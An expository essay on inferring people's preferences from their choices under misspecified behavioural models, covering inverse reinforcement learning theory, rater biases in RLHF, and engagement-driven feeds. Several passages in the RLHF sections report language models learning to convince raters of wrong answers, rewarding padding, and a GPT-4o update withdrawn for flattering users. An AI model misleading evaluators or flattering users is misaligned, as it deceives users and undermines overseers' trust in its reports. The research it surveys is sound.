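A woman who breaks an axiom may have a stable preference and express it badly, may find the options too hard to value, or may have had no preference until she had to choose. These explanations predict different results in experiments that change one thing at a time:

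| What the researcher does | Stable preference, badly expressed | Options hard to value | Preference made up on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives arguments for both sides, in random order | she ends with the same choice in either order | the order matters little, and her choices stay erratic | her choice depends on which argument she reads last |
| States what each option pays on average | little change | the pattern shrinks | she remains open to influence from wording and anchors |
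| Removes the risk but keeps the arithmetic | a pattern due to risk disappears | the pattern remains | no clear prediction |
| Asks again months later with a new random anchor | about the same answer | similar errors | a different answer, unless she remembers the first |

The explanations can all be partly true, so researchers need to measure how much each contributes. For prices, they could assume that

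price = stable value + w·anchor + noise

and ask the same people twice, with a new random anchor each time. Only the stable value carries over from one occasion to the next, so the correlation between the two prices is the share of the variation that comes from stable values. Suppose people's stable values for a bottle of wine have a standard deviation of $10, the noise has one of $5, and the anchors are random whole numbers from 0 to 99. If w is 0.5, about what the keyboard bids imply, the correlation will be 0.30. If w is 0.1, it will be 0.75.

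However, a high correlation between earlier and later prices would not establish a lasting preference if the first anchor keeps influencing people. In another of their noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues gave people several anchors in turn, and the first influenced their later prices more than the newer ones did. A price that stays the same for months may therefore reflect either a lasting preference or the memory of an arbitrary anchor. A researcher who had assigned the first anchor at random could check whether later prices still followed it, but an observer who has only a shopper's purchases does not know which price she saw first.

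## What a wrong model of the decision-maker costs

An observer who sees only a shopper's purchases will always have a somewhat inaccurate model of how she chooses. He can still use such a model if small errors in it cause only small errors in the preferences he infers, but he cannot trust it if a small error can lead him to infer the opposite preferences. By 2024, theorists had results supporting both possibilities.

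### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer with unlimited data who assumes the wrong model of a person's behaviour. They asked whether the rewards he infers would identify her best policy, and whether those rewards would rank all possible policies correctly.

| Observer's model | When he finds the best policy | When he ranks every policy correctly |
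|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | only if she does choose optimally, and takes every optimal action at times | never |
| Boltzmann model | if she takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | if she follows the model, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | if she follows the model, with any weight on randomness |

In the last model, a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

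Suppose a woman's utilities for flats A, B and C are 9, 7 and 6, and she takes A 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that she likes A best, but wrongly ranks C above B. If she followed the Boltzmann model with a different β from the one he assumes, he would get the whole ranking right, because a wrong β stretches or shrinks all the gaps between the utilities he infers by the same factor. The factor is the same across situations only if her β is too. If she chooses flats carefully and lunches carelessly, he will exaggerate how much she cares about flats compared with lunch.

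The woman who takes the first flat worth at least 5 to her fails even the weaker condition. When flat C is worth 9 to her and flat A is worth 6, she takes A whenever she sees it first, so her most frequent choice is not the best one.

All three models lose their guarantees if the observer is wrong about how much she discounts the future. Suppose she values money at face value and discounts it by a factor of 0.91 a year, but he assumes 0.90. He offers her £900 now in return for £1,000 in a year. To her the loan is worth 900 − 910 = −£10, so she will accept only if he adds at least £10. By his calculation she should be indifferent without the extra £10, so he wrongly concludes that she dislikes being in debt. If he offers £900,000 in return for £1 million, he will overestimate this dislike by £10,000. An error about probabilities has similar effects. A one-percentage-point error in the chance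 of winning £1 million changes the value of a bet by £10,000.

In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the error will be about 0.5 or more for some reward functions.

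They also proved that two people can behave almost identically and have nearly opposite rewards, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. For example, a woman who values two flats at 6.01 and 6 takes the first 50.25% of the time under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and a woman with those values swapped takes it 49.75% of the time. If an agent confused the two women, each would lose only 0.01 units of reward. The mistake becomes serious if he applies his inference to other flats. He might conclude that one of them slightly likes traffic noise, and find her a flat beside a motorway.

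These are worst cases, and an observer can avoid some of them by ruling out strange reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but add that the observer must then be sure the true reward function is not among those ruled out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fully describes which departures each standard model tolerates.

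### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful, although they also began with a worst case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function may favour high numbers or low ones. She behaves as the observer assumes, except that if she strongly favours low numbers, she is also drawn to a tiny interval around the one number he observes. If that number is high, he concludes that she likes high numbers when she may like low ones. The interval can be so narrow that her behaviour hardly differs from his model.

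Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since her quirk has to coincide with his data. They proved that under certain conditions

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error is the average logarithm of the ratio of the decision-maker's actual probability of taking an action to the probability the model assigns to it. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood of her actions responds to changes in her rewards, and it must be greater than zero. Roughly, this condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

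It also fails for the satisficing flat-hunter. If flat C's value to her rises from 6 to 9, she still takes A, so c is zero and the formula puts no limit on the observer's error. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of behaviour Simon thought was common.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated characters who overestimated their control over where they moved, undervalued the future or were still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the observer's model became more accurate. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers inferred the pad's position from how people flew, starting with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually blending in a model trained on the players'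 own flights. The inferred position became more accurate as they blended in more of the second model.

The researchers knew where the pad was, so they could check their answer. But they had only one number to infer, and every model they tried was a mixture of the perfect pilot and the actual players. The experiment does not show what happens when a new model of a person is better in one respect and worse in another.

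Skalse and Abate also object to measuring errors by squared distance. By that measure, inferring a reward of −0.01 when the true reward is 0.01 is a small error, but it mistakes something a person likes for something she dislikes. They add that Hong and colleagues assumed only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

### A known bias as a source of information

An observer who knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more about her preferences than he could if she were perfectly rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person on an icy grid, standing near a hole. One prize is above her and another is below. One is worth 4 to her and the other 1, but the observer does not know which. A rational person would move away from the hole in either case, in case she slipped, so he learns nothing from this move about which prize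 she prefers. An optimist ignores the danger and heads straight for the prize she prefers.

Chan and colleagues model optimism by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(ω × value) and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example, ω is 3.16. If the prize is worth 4 and falling into the hole is worth −10, this divides the odds of falling by exp(3.16 × 14), or more than 10^19, so the optimist acts as though she cannot fall.

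Her optimism misleads an observer who does not know about it. Suppose a step gives her a 90% chance of a prize and a 10% chance of losing 10, and she takes it instead of a safe reward of 3. If he thinks she has judged the risk correctly, he will conclude the prize is worth more than about 4.4 to her, because 0.9 × 4.4 − 1 is about 3. But she is certain she will win, so the prize may be worth only slightly more than 3 to her.

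Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated tasks. For every kind except one based on prospect theory, the simulated person revealed more about their preferences at some strength of bias than a rational person would. They found the same pattern in a simulated driving task, where the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information the observer gains |
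|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned furthest ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever her preferences were. The short-sighted drivers sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed.

An observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model could do worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour. For example, after the flat-hunter has taken A in three searches, a Boltzmann observer puts the odds at 8,100 to 1 that she likes A best, although the true odds are even. Chan and colleagues score an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the truth, so lower scores are better. The Boltzmann observer scores almost 0 if she likes A best and 9 if she likes C best, or 4.5 on average. Someone who ignored her choices would score ln 2, about 0.69, in both cases.

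In many of the simulations, a model that included the person's actual bias did better than the Boltzmann model, even when the assumed strength of that bias was wrong. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming the person had none. Each simulated person had one bias from a known list, whereas real people have a mixture, including some that nobody has described.

More recent work clarifies which errors are tolerable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an observer with the wrong behavioural model still gets a definite reward function from the data, but it may not be the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. It proves that, with enough data, the inferred reward works about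 as well in new environments as the demonstrator's mistaken reward would. The proof assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, which may not hold for a satisficer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for modelling people's biases also assume that behaviour stays the same over time. A player who is getting better at Lunar Lander would violate this assumption.

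### Learning from ratings

AI companies have a similar problem when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

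P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer A in 80% of comparisons, the formula gives a gap of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, between the two scores.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways raters can break this assumption, one of which is by differing from one another. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits the raters evenly, as it would if half ranked the answers B, A, C and half C, A, B. The reward model gives all three answers the same score in both cases, although B is nobody's favourite in the first and A is nobody's favourite in the second. Developers could tell the cases apart by asking each rater to rank all three answers.

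Preferences can also form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which raters prefer answer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, so the reward model can only approximate them. With a fourth answer, a, included, raters favour a and b over c and d on average, measured in log-odds, but the best-fitting reward model gives c and d the higher average score.

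### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters have little time for each comparison, and researchers have measured several shortcuts they seem to take. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that training language models with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement obtained from RLHF. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) varied how assertive answers sounded and showed that raters missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons and found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred.

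These preferences are not always mistakes, since a long answer may contain more useful information and a user's beliefs may be true. But the comparisons alone don't show whether raters liked an answer for its length or its content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if the preferred answers in a dataset are often detailed or polite, a reward model trained on it may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

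Hiring more raters does not solve the problem if they share a shortcut. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 100 words longer. A fifth of raters always choose the longer one, and the rest split evenly. The longer answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. With a million raters, the developers would only measure this 0.41 more precisely. If the reward model adds the same amount for every further 100 words, a language model can gain about 2 points by padding an answer with 500 words, as much as it would gain from an improvement that 88% of raters preferred.

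*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if working conditions affect many distressed raters in the same way, the effect can survive averaging and enter the reward model. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show how large the effect is.

Training language models on raters' scores can make the raters' mistakes more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

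A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose using a different β for each comparison. They ask a second language model to estimate the probability D that a bias explains the rater's choice, and then set

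β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion, D, at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. When two answers start with equal scores, a comparison with the lower D has about 55 times as much influence on the reward model as one with the higher D, so one sound comparison can outweigh three biased ones. The second language model assesses the choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps her full influence.

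Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to elicit 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers generated comparisons that favoured the biased answer in fixed proportions. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

| Biased comparisons for each sound one | Correct answers, β always 1 | Correct answers, β varies |
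|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method did not significantly reduce the model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It also improved a second language model from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller set of only 21 questions, the method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a constant β, but the gain over the original model was not statistically significant.

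These gains depend on how well the second language model detects bias. Varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. Overall, it identified the more biased of two answers in 82% of pairs. Always choosing the answer it identified as less biased would therefore have worked better than the trained model did when there were three biased comparisons for each sound one. Much of the improvement may come from the second model's judgments rather than from extracting better information from raters.

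The experiment used no human raters, and its questions had correct answers. If a rater prefers a formal letter to a friendly one, there may be no correct answer for a second language model to recognise. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a program decide which preferences to discount risks paternalism. Their method also uses a known bias only as a reason to ignore someone, whereas Chan and colleagues' observer learned from it.

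### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies learn from clicks, likes and replies, which people produce even more quickly than ratings. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this behaviour with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they had about 800 Twitter users judge tweets from both the feed that Twitter's algorithm had ranked to increase engagement and a list of the latest tweets from accounts the users followed.

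Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the latest political tweets. Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Engagement therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to only some of what people want.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) model a user as having an impulsive side that wants to see the next item and a reflective side that cares whether the visit is worth her time. So even a company that wants only to make her happy can fail to do so if it measures engagement.

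Suppose she opens an app to read a message worth 10 units to her, and each item she looks at, including the message, takes time worth 1 unit. The table shows four versions of the app.

| What follows the message | Items per visit | Value of each later item | Her gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull posts | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Good articles | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Clips she finds hard to resist | 5 | 0 | 5 |
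| Clips she finds even harder to resist | 12 | 0 | −2 |

Replacing the dull posts with good articles or with clips raises engagement by the same amount, but the articles make her better off and the clips make her worse off. If the company keeps making the clips harder to resist, engagement will rise until her reflective side decides to delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a steady rise in engagement followed by a sudden departure can occur when users have inconsistent preferences.

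### Stated preferences are biased too

Surveys may be no more reliable than clicks as evidence of what people want. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. The ratings used in RLHF are also stated preferences, and they favour long, confident and flattering responses. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but it also showed users fewer tweets from the other side of politics. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who check an inferred reward by asking people about it have to make assumptions about how people answer.

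The objection is right that surveys cannot serve as the standard of truth. But clicks and surveys tend to go wrong for different reasons, so a disagreement between them is informative. Suppose that

click score = value + temptation

survey score = value + desire to look good

A video that scores 8 on clicks and 2 on surveys must be 6 units more tempting than it is respectable. Its value to the viewer could still be 2 if the survey is accurate, or 8 if the clicks are. To find that value, an observer needs a third measurement with different errors, such as what the viewer chooses in advance.

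In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their future phone use, and those who had this option used their phones substantially less. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Advance choices can be wrong too, since someone may underestimate how much she will enjoy tomorrow's videos. An observer who treats the limit as her real preference is therefore still making a normative assumption.

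### How much modelling is enough?

A better model of a person is useful only if it would change what someone does for her. Suppose an assistant has to choose a flat for the woman who took A once. Her utilities for A, B and C are either 9, 7 and 6 or 6, 7 and 9. If the assistant assumes the Boltzmann model, it calculates a 4.7% chance that she likes C best, so picking A has an expected loss of 0.14 units of utility. If it assumes that she satisfices with a standard of 5, the chance is 50% and the expected loss is 1.5 units.

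The assistant could also ask her, but that would take some of her time. If the time needed for a reliable answer were worth 0.1 units to her, the assistant should ask under both models, and if it were worth 2, the assistant should ask under neither. The choice of model affects whether to ask only if that time is worth between 0.14 and 1.5 units. A developer could make the same calculation with several models that fit the data about equally well, and stop refining them once they all lead to the same decision or the remaining differences do little harm.

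This procedure is only as good as the list of models. If every model on it assumes that people compare all their options, their estimates may agree and still be wrong about a satisficer. Researchers could look for such gaps by paying participants according to set rules, so that they know what participants want. A team that doesn't know the rules would infer them from participants' behaviour, and researchers would measure how much participants would earn if an assistant acted on that team's conclusions in a new task. The tasks should include some in which people stop searching early, since the guarantees are weakest there.

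For ratings, researchers could add padding to randomly chosen answers, measure how much it changes people's choices, and then have other raters study the same answers without a time limit. Developers have good reason to correct for the preference for padding if it disappears, but if it persists, raters may like longer answers. For feeds, companies could assign different rankings at random and, several weeks later, ask users which one they want for the following month. If a ranking gets more clicks but users choose it less often, the company has more reason to improve its model of users than if the ranking does better on both measures.
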